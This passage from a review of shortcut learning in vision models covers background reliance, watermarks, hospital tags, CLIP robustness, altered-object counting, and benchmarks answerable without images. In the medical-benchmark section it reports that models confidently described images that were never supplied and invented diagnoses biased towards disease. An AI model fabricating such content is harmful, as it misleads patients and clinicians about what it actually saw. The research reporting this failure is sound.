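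Xiao and colleagues measured how much networks rely on backgrounds by cutting out the objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 82.3% when the new background came from another image of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Cutting and pasting therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points even when the background still matched the label, perhaps because of ragged edges or odd lighting. Only the further drop of 6 points measures reliance on the background as a clue to the class. Across the five ImageNet-trained networks tested, this further drop ranged from 6 to 14 points.

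Given only backgrounds, the same five networks classified 12–21% of the images correctly. Networks trained on backgrounds did far better, so the backgrounds contained much more information than the five networks were using.

Random backgrounds are also less misleading than the worst-case ones. Using a network trained only on images from the nine classes, Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network assign the object to the background's class. The most misleading insect background caused this error for 52% of the objects that weren't insects. Xiao and colleagues also estimate that, for about 35% of images, such networks need the background to classify the image correctly. That figure is probably too high, because it includes every image that a network classified correctly in its original form and incorrectly on a random background, even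 if cutting and pasting the object caused the error.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch between objects and their backgrounds. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with plausible scenery and pasted in objects from 918 classes. For each scene, they ranked the classes by similarity to the original object. In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell as the pasted object became less similar to the original, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from one end of the scale to the other. Six representative models also identified the missing object from the filled-in background alone in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes.

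Bersch and colleagues based the ranking on the final-layer weights that ten trained classifiers use for each class, counting two classes as similar if their weights pointed in similar directions. The same decline appeared when they used features from networks trained without labels, but not in the same form when they used distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The result therefore applies to classes that networks represent similarly, which are not quite the same as objects that belong together. In a minority of scenes, more often ones with buildings, rooms or other human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less similar.

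In some cases where one vision transformer wrongly classified an image by its background, many of the image patches still pointed to the right object. Most of the loss in accuracy, however, came from images in which few patches pointed to the object.

Pasted objects always look somewhat artificial. Camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the wild, provide a more natural test because each one photographs many animals against a nearly constant background. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used images from twenty camera traps. The classification error was 19.06% on new images from the training locations and 41.04% on images from other locations. A new location changes the lighting and camera angle as well as the scenery, so this large increase in error may not be due to the background alone.

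The cow on the beach, probably the best-known example of a background shortcut, comes from the same work. It consists of three pictures chosen as illustrations. Geirhos and colleagues add the reverse case, in which a network might label a green hillside without animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Both examples illustrate the idea, but neither measures how often the error happens.

### Companion objects

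Other objects in the picture can also predict the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study a background and a companion object together in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In the training set, 95% of the vehicles of each kind appear on a matching background, such as an alley for city cars or a forest road for country vehicles. Independently, 95% appear beside a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for city cars or a cow for country vehicles. In only 0.25% of the training images, neither the background nor the object matches the vehicle.

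*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 with standard training reaches 98.5% accuracy on this dataset when the cues occur in the same proportions as in training. The other figures below are calculated from the accuracy drops it lists.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same proportions as in training | 98.5% |
| Background conflicts with the vehicle | 90.2% |
| Companion object conflicts with the vehicle | 88.4% |
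| Both conflict with the vehicle | 37.1% |

The two losses are not additive. When only one cue conflicts with the vehicle, the other still supports the right answer, and the network is usually correct. When both conflict, accuracy falls below the chance level of 50%, so the network is mostly following the surroundings. A test that changes one cue at a time can therefore make a network look much more robust than it is.

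Li, Evtimov and colleagues added these cues themselves. Finding companion objects in an existing dataset is harder, because someone first has to suspect them, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes to check.

### Searching ImageNet class by class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used a trained network to find candidate shortcuts. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five units in the network's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class. Crowdworkers viewed the images and image regions that activated each unit and judged whether it responded to the object itself or to something else. They judged 160 of the 1,160 units, spread over 93 classes, to be spurious. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt), all five units were spurious.

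These judgements concern the network that supplied the candidates, so Singla and Feizi tested a standard ResNet-50 separately. They added mild visual noise either to the spurious regions of an image or to the object. The network's normal accuracy on "drake", the male duck, was 95.4%. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, whereas noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object. But the drake is an extreme case, and averaged over all the classes, noise on the object lowered accuracy about as much as noise on its surroundings.

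Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that this test doesn't show whether a feature is harmful. They call a feature harmful if it triggers the label even when the object is absent. A network might need water in the image to answer "drake" without giving that answer for every image of water. Their own search covered all 1,000 classes and took one person about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

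They then looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object, which avoids the artefacts of pasting, masking and noise. The networks they tested labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The feeder was clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images, but it still overrode other evidence. The networks labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

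An ordinary test would probably miss errors like these. Few of ImageNet's test images show an empty bird feeder, and when a hummingbird is on the feeder, the feeder only makes the right answer more likely. But other features lower test accuracy because two classes share them. For example, jets of water appear more often in training images of fireboats than in those of fountains, and networks mislabel many fountains as fireboats.

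Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They drew these from the highest-ranked candidates in a collection of nine million, and kept only those that at least two of four classifiers mislabelled. They then scored models by how often they gave the class a higher probability for a real photograph of the object than for a photograph of the feature alone. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of photograph apart would score 0.5. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained only on ImageNet, scored 0.803. The photographs prove that the errors exist and allow comparisons between models, but because they were selected for causing errors, the scores don't measure how common the errors are.

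The two searches also give different totals. Neuhaus and colleagues report that Singla and Feizi's method found 630 features in 357 classes, apparently after it was extended to all of ImageNet. The counts depend on how many candidates people inspect and how strict they are. The method also missed the bird feeder, because the top units for "hummingbird" all responded to similar pictures.

### Tags, borders and watermarks

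Some cues are not part of the photographed scene. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard dataset of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a tag near the bottom edge that names the picture's source. The researchers found the tag using an attribution map, which estimates how much each region of an image contributed to a decision. The map showed that one classifier relied mainly on the corner with the text.

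They then edited individual pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. This is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, although it comes from single images and not from a measured drop in accuracy over the whole test set.

The classifier that relied on the horse tag was a Fisher-vector classifier, not a deep network. This older method summarises hand-designed local measurements of an image and separates the classes with a linear rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a deep network, and removing the tag left its answer virtually unchanged. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older method, because the network had trained on different pictures, from the 2012 edition of the dataset. Later papers often don't make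 the distinction between the two classifiers clear. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the horse tag as an example of what neural networks might learn. On horses, the two classifiers had almost the same average precision (80.5% and 81.6%), a measure of how well they rank pictures with the object above the rest, so no one could have told from those scores that one of them relied on the tag.

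The deep network used a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels. Aeroplane pictures usually have sky at the edges, so the padding produced smooth blue strips, which the network learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Its output changed strongly when Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the borders in another way. The padding had created this cue, so nobody could have found it in the original photographs.

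ImageNet contains a shortcut similar to the horse tag. Many training pictures of cartons, or cardboard boxes, have a Chinese watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or its contact person. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's standard test set have this watermark, so the test is not quite i.i.d. for this class. A ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of those test pictures correctly, compared with 76% of test images overall.

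To test whether models relied on watermarks, Li, Evtimov and colleagues placed a transparent one, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated, over every image in the test set. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across the models they tested was 10.7 points. Part of this loss may have occurred because large characters across the middle of a picture make the object harder to see. But the watermark raised accuracy on the carton class from 48% to 88%, and obscuring the object can't explain an improvement. The characters didn't have to match those in the training pictures, so the network seems to respond to the presence of a watermark rather than its wording.

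*Mark My Words* (2023) reports that Chinese watermarks affect many other ImageNet classes in all the networks it examines. *SwordBench* (2026) planted a similar cue on purpose by training classifiers on ImageNet pictures overlaid with the name of the class shown. For some classes, overlaying the name of a different class then lowered accuracy significantly.

### Medical images

In a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, a network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff had placed in the picture. Because hospitals differ in their rates of pneumonia, the network could then predict the disease reasonably well while learning little about it.

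Suppose, as an invented example, that one hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which show pneumonia, and another supplies 1,000, 20 of which show it. A classifier that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at the first the same high score and every patient at the second the same low score. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without at random, the patient with pneumonia gets the higher score about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital alone, the figure is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

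The evidence in the well-known pneumonia case is somewhat indirect. A network can identify the hospital from the images, so the cue is present. The network also performs worse at other hospitals, which shows that something it learned doesn't carry over. Together, these findings make it likely that the network relies on hospital identity, but they don't isolate that cause, because new hospitals also have different patients and machines.

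Removing the suspected mark is a more direct test. Li, Evtimov and colleagues cite a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues in which COVID-19 classifiers performed significantly worse once cues such as hospital tags were removed from the X-rays. This is closer to the horse tag experiment, because the mark is removed while the patient's lungs stay the same.

Other cues are traces of earlier medical decisions, such as the ink around skin lesions in the example from D'Amour and colleagues. A chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let air out of the chest when a lung has collapsed, is another. A classifier that relied on the ink or the tube would be least useful for the patients who need it most, those whom no doctor has yet examined or treated. Whether such a trace counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the classifier is for.

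### Cues that people do not notice

Some cues are spread over the whole image, which makes them harder to see than a hospital tag. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, where low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as shading from one side to the other, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Şirin and colleagues studied which frequencies networks use when the label depends on fine, repeating patterns, as in microscope slides of bowel tissue, textiles and types of ground.

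A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images was tested on images with narrow bands of frequencies removed, one band at a time. The lowest band mattered most by far, accounting for 24% of the accuracy on the tissue slides and 28% on the ground images. This test could exaggerate the band's role, because the lowest frequency is the average level of each colour channel, and removing it produces images unlike any the network was trained on.

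Retraining gives better evidence. When Şirin and colleagues removed some low frequencies from both the training and the test images, accuracy on i.i.d. test data rose by up to 10%. For the tissue slides, it rose from 84% to 88%. The low frequencies had apparently kept the network from learning more informative detail. Relying on them is a shortcut in a wider sense than usual, because it lowers accuracy on i.i.d. tests as well. It resembles the artificial case from Shah and colleagues in which networks relied on a simple but unreliable feature instead of complex features that predicted the label perfectly.

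The gains on changed images were larger but are harder to interpret. When the researchers added artificial fog to the test images, removing low frequencies improved accuracy by up to 40%. But fog consists largely of low frequencies, so removing them after adding the fog also removed much of the fog. In a more natural test, with photographs of objects in surroundings the network hadn't been trained on, the gains were 4% and 8%.

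Models trained specifically for pathology don't all avoid the problem. Hibou-L, which learned from tissue images, reached 90% accuracy on the slides, and removing the lowest frequencies barely affected it. CONCH, which learned from tissue images and text, reached 82%, less than the much smaller ResNet-50, and its accuracy fell sharply without the low frequencies. Şirin and colleagues interpret this drop as a heavy bias towards low frequencies. But by their definition, removing a shortcut should improve accuracy, so the drop is evidence that CONCH relies on low frequencies, not that they are a shortcut.

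### Traces of the camera and the file

JPEG compression, resizing and camera settings also leave faint patterns in an image's pixels. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues found in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) that these patterns are related to what the pictures show. In LAION, a collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. In ImageNet, the association between class and JPEG settings is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

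They tested separately whether a network's internal features contain the traces and whether the network relies on them. For the first test, they trained a linear classifier to predict the JPEG settings or the type of camera from the features. The classifier did far better than chance for ordinary ImageNet networks.

To find out whether the traces affect recognition, Stojnić and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images. In one condition, only the images of the correct class had the same JPEG settings as the test image. In the other, only the images of the wrong classes did. If compression had no effect on recognition, a network's accuracy would be the same in both. The difference was 2.0 points for a network trained on computer-generated pictures of the ImageNet classes, and they describe its sensitivity as comparable to that of a network trained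 on the real photographs. For resizing, the difference was 6.1 points. Ordinary training therefore produces networks that encode these traces clearly but rely on them only slightly.

In a controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and varied how consistently the training images followed the assignment. As the association became stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same association and fell on the original test images. The networks also became more sensitive to traces that the experiment had not manipulated, such as those left by resizing and by the make of the camera. In the ordinary network, the JPEG settings were easy to read from the early layers but harder to read from the deeper ones, as if later processing had discarded them. With a strong association, they remained easy to read from the deeper layers.

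Geirhos and colleagues mention experiments, including work by Malhotra and colleagues, in which networks based their decision on a single predictive pixel and ignored the rest of the image. They compare this with blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts the food just as well. Gradient starvation would produce the same behaviour in a network.

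Whole datasets also have recognisable signatures, as Torralba and Efros demonstrated in 2011. Liu and He returned to the question more recently. Stojnić and colleagues summarise that even datasets built for similar purposes can be different enough to tell apart. These differences show only that a cue is present. If all the training images come from one dataset, every class shares its signature, so it can't help predict the label. The signature becomes a possible shortcut when someone combines datasets with different class frequencies, as happened when X-rays from several hospitals went into one training set.

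The table sets out how much of the evidence for the main cases concerns presence and how much concerns reliance.

| Dataset and cue | Evidence that the cue is present | Evidence that a model relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, background | Networks trained on backgrounds alone get 40–50% right in nine classes | A random-class background costs 6–14 points more than a same-class one |
| Camera traps, location | Each camera has a nearly constant background | Error rises from 19% to 41% at new locations, but other things change too |
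| ImageNet "drake", water | Crowdworkers judged the cue not to be part of the bird | Noise on the surroundings costs at least 41.5 points, noise on the bird at most 4.6 |
| ImageNet "hummingbird", feeder | Clearly visible in about 15% of training images | Networks answer "hummingbird" for a feeder alone |
| PASCAL VOC "horse", source tag | On about a fifth of horse pictures | Adding the tag turns a car into a horse for a Fisher-vector classifier; the deep network ignores its removal |
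| ImageNet "carton", watermark | On many training images | A watermark raises carton accuracy from 48% to 88% |
| Chest X-rays, hospital | A network identifies the hospital system almost perfectly | Performance falls at new hospitals, but other things change too |
| ImageNet, JPEG settings | A linear classifier reads them from a network's features | About 2 points |
| Image collections, dataset signature | Collections are distinguishable | None unless the dataset predicts the label |

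## Do larger models and vision-language training remove shortcuts?

Vision-language models learn from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, which is a good reason to expect them to have fewer shortcuts. Hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures probably include many exceptions to familiar shortcuts, such as empty bird feeders, cartons without watermarks and gulls in car parks.

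Early results with CLIP supported this. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, so it can classify a new picture without further training by finding which sentence of the form "A photo of a flamingo" matches it best. It did far better than ImageNet-trained networks on o.o.d. tests designed for ImageNet, but this may have been because its training set contained pictures like the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) checked this by removing the training images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own training images do. The retrained models lost little accuracy and stayed far ahead of comparable ImageNet-trained networks.

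*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was also more robust than linear classifiers to a set of distractors that included 50 of the ImageNet shortcuts from Neuhaus and colleagues. Larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. But the paper also found over 220 failure cases in CLIP. Some came from misleading visual cues, and others from writing in the picture or from ambiguous labels such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

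### Correlations in web data

Tests built around ImageNet's shortcuts can miss the ones a model learns from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built CounterAnimal, a test based on CLIP's own errors. They collected 300–800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept the animals for which a small CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The final dataset has 45 classes and 13,100 photographs.

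The small CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Its overall drop of 30 points is probably inflated, because Wang and colleagues used this model to choose the groups. Other CLIP models give a fairer estimate of the drop.

| CLIP model and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
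| ViT-B/16, 400 million LAION images | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16, 2 billion LAION images | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger), 2 billion LAION images | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (largest), 2 billion LAION images | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14, 1 billion more carefully filtered images | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Five times as much data of the same kind reduced the drop by only one point. Larger models and better-filtered data reduced it much more.

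ImageNet-trained networks had smaller drops in accuracy than CLIP models, and Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP isn't always the more robust of the two. But their comparison is biased against CLIP, because they chose photographs that were hard for it. Many earlier tests were biased the other way, because researchers had chosen them for being hard for ImageNet networks, so neither kind of test can show which is more robust.

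It's also doubtful that the background causes the whole drop. Vultures are usually flying when seen against the sky and perched when seen in a tree, so the bird itself looks different. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of CLIP's error on CounterAnimal to viewpoint, size and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only cause, because some CLIP models still had a gap of more than 5 points with a method that concentrates on the object.

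### Counting the cost of a rule in bits

Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression in their theory of when more data removes a shortcut. To send someone the labels for N images they already have, you could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the information needed to correct its mistakes. The total length of the message is L + N × c, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and c is its average cross-entropy loss per label in bits (using log₂ instead of ln). An ideal learner picks the rule with the shortest total message.

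In an invented example with three rules, the shortcut is short and right 95% of the time. The intended rule is longer and right 99% of the time. The third rule also identifies which hospital or camera each image came from and adjusts its answer for that source. It is right 99.9% of the time in training but unreliable on images from a new source. If the shortcut gives each of its answers a probability of 0.95, encoding a label takes an average of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits.

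| Rule | Bits to describe it | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 images | Total for 20,000 | Total for 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.286 | **390** | 5,800 | 286,000 |
| Intended rule | 1,000 | 0.081 | 1,080 | **2,600** | 82,000 |
| Intended rule plus source | 10,000 | 0.011 | 10,000 | 10,200 | **21,000** |

The intended rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but uses 0.205 fewer bits per label, so it becomes the better choice at about 4,400 images. The third rule becomes better still at about 130,000. More data therefore helps up to about 4,400 images and does harm beyond about 130,000, where the learner starts to use cues that fail elsewhere.

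Variety matters as well as quantity. If a more varied collection reduced the shortcut's accuracy to 80%, the information needed to correct its errors would rise to 0.72 bits per label, and the learner would prefer the intended rule from about 1,400 images. If the shortcut had no exceptions, no amount of data would make the learner give it up. The theory is consistent with the small benefit of extra LAION images in CounterAnimal, although that experiment wasn't designed to test it.

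Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to tell whether coloured handwritten digits were below 5. In the first test, the digit's shape determined the label and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on shape when they had more. In the second test, shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Colour could predict the label more accurately, but which colour went with which label differed between two sources of images, and a network could identify the source only by memorising 50 small pixel patterns for each one. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with more data they learned the patterns and largely stopped using shape.

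Across many versions of these tests, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. But Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's length from how quickly a network learned that feature on its own. The theory can therefore predict which of several known features will win, but it can't be used to identify the simple ones from the images alone. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers, and someone would have to list the competing features before applying the method to web data. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have already learned part of the complex rule, so these models need fewer new images to learn the rest.

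### Finding shortcuts from a model's errors

Newer vision-language models give written answers to questions about pictures. Nobody can search all their training data for misleading correlations, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from errors instead. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these as possible shortcut errors, and human reviewers accepted 194. In one typical case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

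For each of these questions, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 questions on which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. With ten pictures per group, 30 points is a difference of three pictures, so a few questions may have passed by chance.

OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 85.5% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% on generated pictures with the cue and 29.0% on the original photographs, where guessing would give 40.7%. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% on the originals means little, because the researchers had selected for its errors. But the other 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, also did worse than guessing, so models from different companies share many of these errors.

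Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures. Its accuracy on shortcuts absent from the fine-tuning data rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They infer that models partly rely on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. But the prominent cue pointed to a wrong answer throughout the fine-tuning data, so the model may instead have learned to discount prominent cues in general, which would be a new shortcut.

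### Counting legs on a five-legged puma

Pumas have four legs in almost every picture, so a model can give the right number without counting. The animal's identity is then the shortcut feature, and the visible number of legs is the intended one. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, separated the two by altering images of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo, or by removing a row from a chessboard.

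Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual version of the subject. The average accuracy drops to about 11% without the yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which the models did about as well as guessing. For animal legs alone, it was 2.1%.

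The models' vision components had captured much of the missing information. A linear classifier trained on the output of such components got 95.3% of the leg counts right. Removing the background also raised the models' accuracy to 38.1% and lowered the share of usual answers to 35.1%. Some of the test was also hard for people under time pressure, who scored between about 45% and 96%.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier for people by using mostly small counts and clearly visible parts. People who saw each picture for a few seconds were right on 98.9% of normal pictures and 97.5% of altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%, and in 77% of their errors on the altered pictures they gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 96.9% on the normal pictures and 47.5% on the altered ones. These scores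 can't be compared directly with those of Vo and colleagues, because the pictures differ and the models here chose from four options.

Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with something removed, compared with 22–36% of those with something added. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture alone seems to trigger the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in these tests. Switching it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

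The evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models tended to do worse than smaller ones. In the newer study, larger models did better in every open model family except Gemma-3.

The size of the failure also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy at counting was 93.2% on original pictures and 15.1% on altered ones. On industrial pictures, its accuracy was higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

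### Benchmarks that models can answer without the images

A model can also take a shortcut by ignoring the image. The wording of the question, the list of options or general medical knowledge may be enough to pick the right answer. This is partly a flaw in the benchmark, because the text predicts answers that are supposed to require the image. A model that ignores the image then gets the same credit as one that examines it.

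Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) asked models the questions from six benchmarks without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. They report that four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. This measure overstates the problem because it counts lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that normally scores 70% would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

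The size of the effect varies. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) cases, and *KMMMU* (2026) removed them from a Korean exam-style benchmark. The table compares some of the results. For *Mirage*, the accuracy without images is calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and benchmark | Published | With images | Without images |
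|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, NEJM cases | September 2025 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | March 2026 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA (microscopy) | March 2026 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | March 2026 | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, KMMMU | April 2026 | 45.2% | 20.4% |

Asadi and colleagues also write that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. By their own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, which scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

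A text-only model provides the clearest evidence of a flaw in a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used regularities in the text. As with Xiao and colleagues' background-only networks, this doesn't prove that other models rely on those regularities.

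A model can work out answers from the text in more than one way. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained a language model on part of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, again without images. On VSI-Bench, which builds its questions from templates, this training raised accuracy by 17.9 points, so the questions contained patterns that a model could learn. Training helped little on the academic benchmark MMMU, but GPT-4o could already answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Prior knowledge is a likely explanation for that score, and rebalancing the answers wouldn't stop a model from using it.

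Asadi and colleagues propose discarding every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. With three models, this removed about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Some of those removals were due to luck, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images on the remaining MicroVQA questions. This score doesn't measure how well the model uses images, because the filter had removed every question it could answer from the text, including some on which the image would also have helped.

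Other studies show that leading models do use images. In *JMed48k* (2026), which covers Japanese medical licensing exams, adding the images to the same questions corrected far more of the proprietary models' answers than it spoiled. Specialised medical models gained much less. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which covers online consultations in China, patients' pictures raised leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. They raise a more practical concern about failed uploads. When no image was provided, more than 60% of the time the models they tested confidently described one anyway, and the diagnoses they invented were biased towards disease.

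### Models of late 2026

The newest evidence, from *CueClash* (November 2026), concerns spatial relations. A short object close to the camera can look taller than a tall one further away, so height in the picture is a poor guide to real height. *CueClash* measures how far models' answers follow the flat picture when they should follow the three-dimensional scene. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 84–86% of questions correctly on three sets of 600, but its shortcut gap was 18–21 points. Leaving out two of the five relations, "between" and "touching", reduced the gap to 7–12 points. Leading models had gaps of only 4–6 points when they received the layout as a map with coordinates, so much of the difficulty lay in recovering the scene from the picture. The leading models ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have helped.

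The strongest models do very well on ordinary pictures. In November 2026, *Vision Evals* (2026), run by the computer-vision company Roboflow, gave Gemini 4 Carbon 90.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 86.5% for counting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.3% on the company's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026). These tests don't use pictures in which the familiar answer conflicts with the visible one, and Claude Sonnet 5's results show that scores with and without that conflict can differ widely. None of the altered-object studies above tested Fable 5.2, Astra or Gemini 4, so these models may or may not share the failures found in earlier ones.

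## How are shortcuts detected, and which changes to training reduce them?

Altering a suspected cue in the test images, as in many of the cases above, reveals only shortcuts that somebody thought to look for. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that a model that passes such a test may still rely on another shortcut instead of the intended feature.

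### What each detection method can miss

Testing for shortcuts by editing images can produce false alarms, because any large edit may change a model's output. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes a procedure that automatically proposes suspected shortcuts, edits each one in the images and measures how much the output changes. A placebo is the same kind of edit but leaves the suspected cue unchanged, such as replacing one water background with another. When the procedure compared each edit with a harmless one such as a flip or a crop, it wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebos as shortcuts. Comparing each edit with a placebo of its own kind removed these false alarms.

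Redundant shortcuts cause the opposite error. In another experiment from the same work, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial cues, such as a coloured border, that all tended to agree with the label. Scrambling one cue rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. Counting changed answers therefore revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the margin revealed all eight.

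Measuring accuracy by group, as in Waterbirds, doesn't require editing images if the test set already contains exceptions to the shortcut. But someone has to label the cue in every test image, and the effect of any unlabeled cue won't be visible in the group averages.

Researchers can use attribution maps to find shortcuts they didn't already suspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for a class back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels, whose shares add up to it. Thousands of maps are too many to inspect one by one, so they grouped similar maps automatically and inspected the groups. For the older classifier that relied on the source tag, the maps of horse pictures fell into four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in an upright picture, and a tag in a wide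 one. Clustering also revealed that the deep network used blue padding around aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand.

Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of analysis to models trained without labels. These models have no class score to divide among the pixels, so a map has to explain something else, such as why the model treats two images as similar.

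An attribution map shows which part of an image a model used, but not which property of that part. If the map highlights a bird, the decision may depend on the bird's outline, colour or feather pattern. Clustering works best when a shortcut has a characteristic place in the image. Low frequencies and JPEG traces cover the whole image, so they may produce no distinctive region for clustering to find.

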